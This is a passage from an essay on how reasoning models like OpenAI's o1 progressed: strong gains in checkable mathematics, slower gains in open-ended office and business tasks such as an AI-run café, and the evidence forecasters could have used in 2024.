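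In November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question that had been open since the 1970s. Scott Aaronson described both in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, appeared the same month. Sixteen months earlier, Wei had said the Millennium Prize problems, which include the hypothesis, were very far away. At the OpenAI forum in October 2024, Parascandolo had put the Riemann hypothesis at the outer edge of his disc of problems.

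Puzzle skill did lead to research, and much faster than the people who built the models expected. But that research was in mathematics, where experts or a program like Lean can check a proof, however hard it was to find. Pachocki also sees "definite transfer" from mathematical reasoning to AI research, and notes that many of OpenAI's best researchers trained as mathematicians. His evidence at the time of the interview was modest, since internal models had so far contributed some minor but useful ideas.

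OpenAI has stopped treating mathematics as its main goal. Pachocki said in the interview that the company now cares more about how useful its next models will be in the real world. In his September essay, he wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics with more effort, but gave priority to automating AI research and alignment.

As o1's release suggested, AI has improved more slowly at work that has no answer key. Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm that an AI agent manages. The agent hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that cannot cook them, and the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. In the summer of 2026, the best model met every requirement in only about 3% of tasks on AA-Briefcase, a test that imitates a month of office work with thousands of disorderly files, though such figures date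 quickly.

### What observers could have noticed in 2024

Forecasters needed to know how cheaply o1 could be improved, whereas customers only needed to know how good it was. The first models trained with a new method can be weak products because the method is at such an early stage. In a January 2025 essay quoted by Epoch AI, Amodei wrote that companies were still spending so little on this kind of training that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, and that they were hurrying to spend hundreds of millions.

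OpenAI's rising curves were not enough to show this, because Ryan Greenblatt had produced a similar curve by repeatedly sampling from GPT-4o. Even Gwern conceded that training like o1's might be a trick that raises test scores once and then gives no further gains.

Researchers with no stake in o1's success provided better evidence. Within weeks of the release, Valmeekam and colleagues found that o1-preview could solve some block puzzles written in random letters, so its improvement was not confined to the contests OpenAI favoured. Tests that autumn also suggested that progress would be slower in writing and in carrying out long tasks.

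The amount of computation was the hardest thing to judge because OpenAI had removed the numbers from its charts. DeepSeek's paper provided a comparison in January 2025, showing that a company could train a model of o1's standard for a small fraction of what pretraining cost. Results came even sooner, in December 2024, when the preview of o3 more than quadrupled o1-preview's score on the ARC puzzles.
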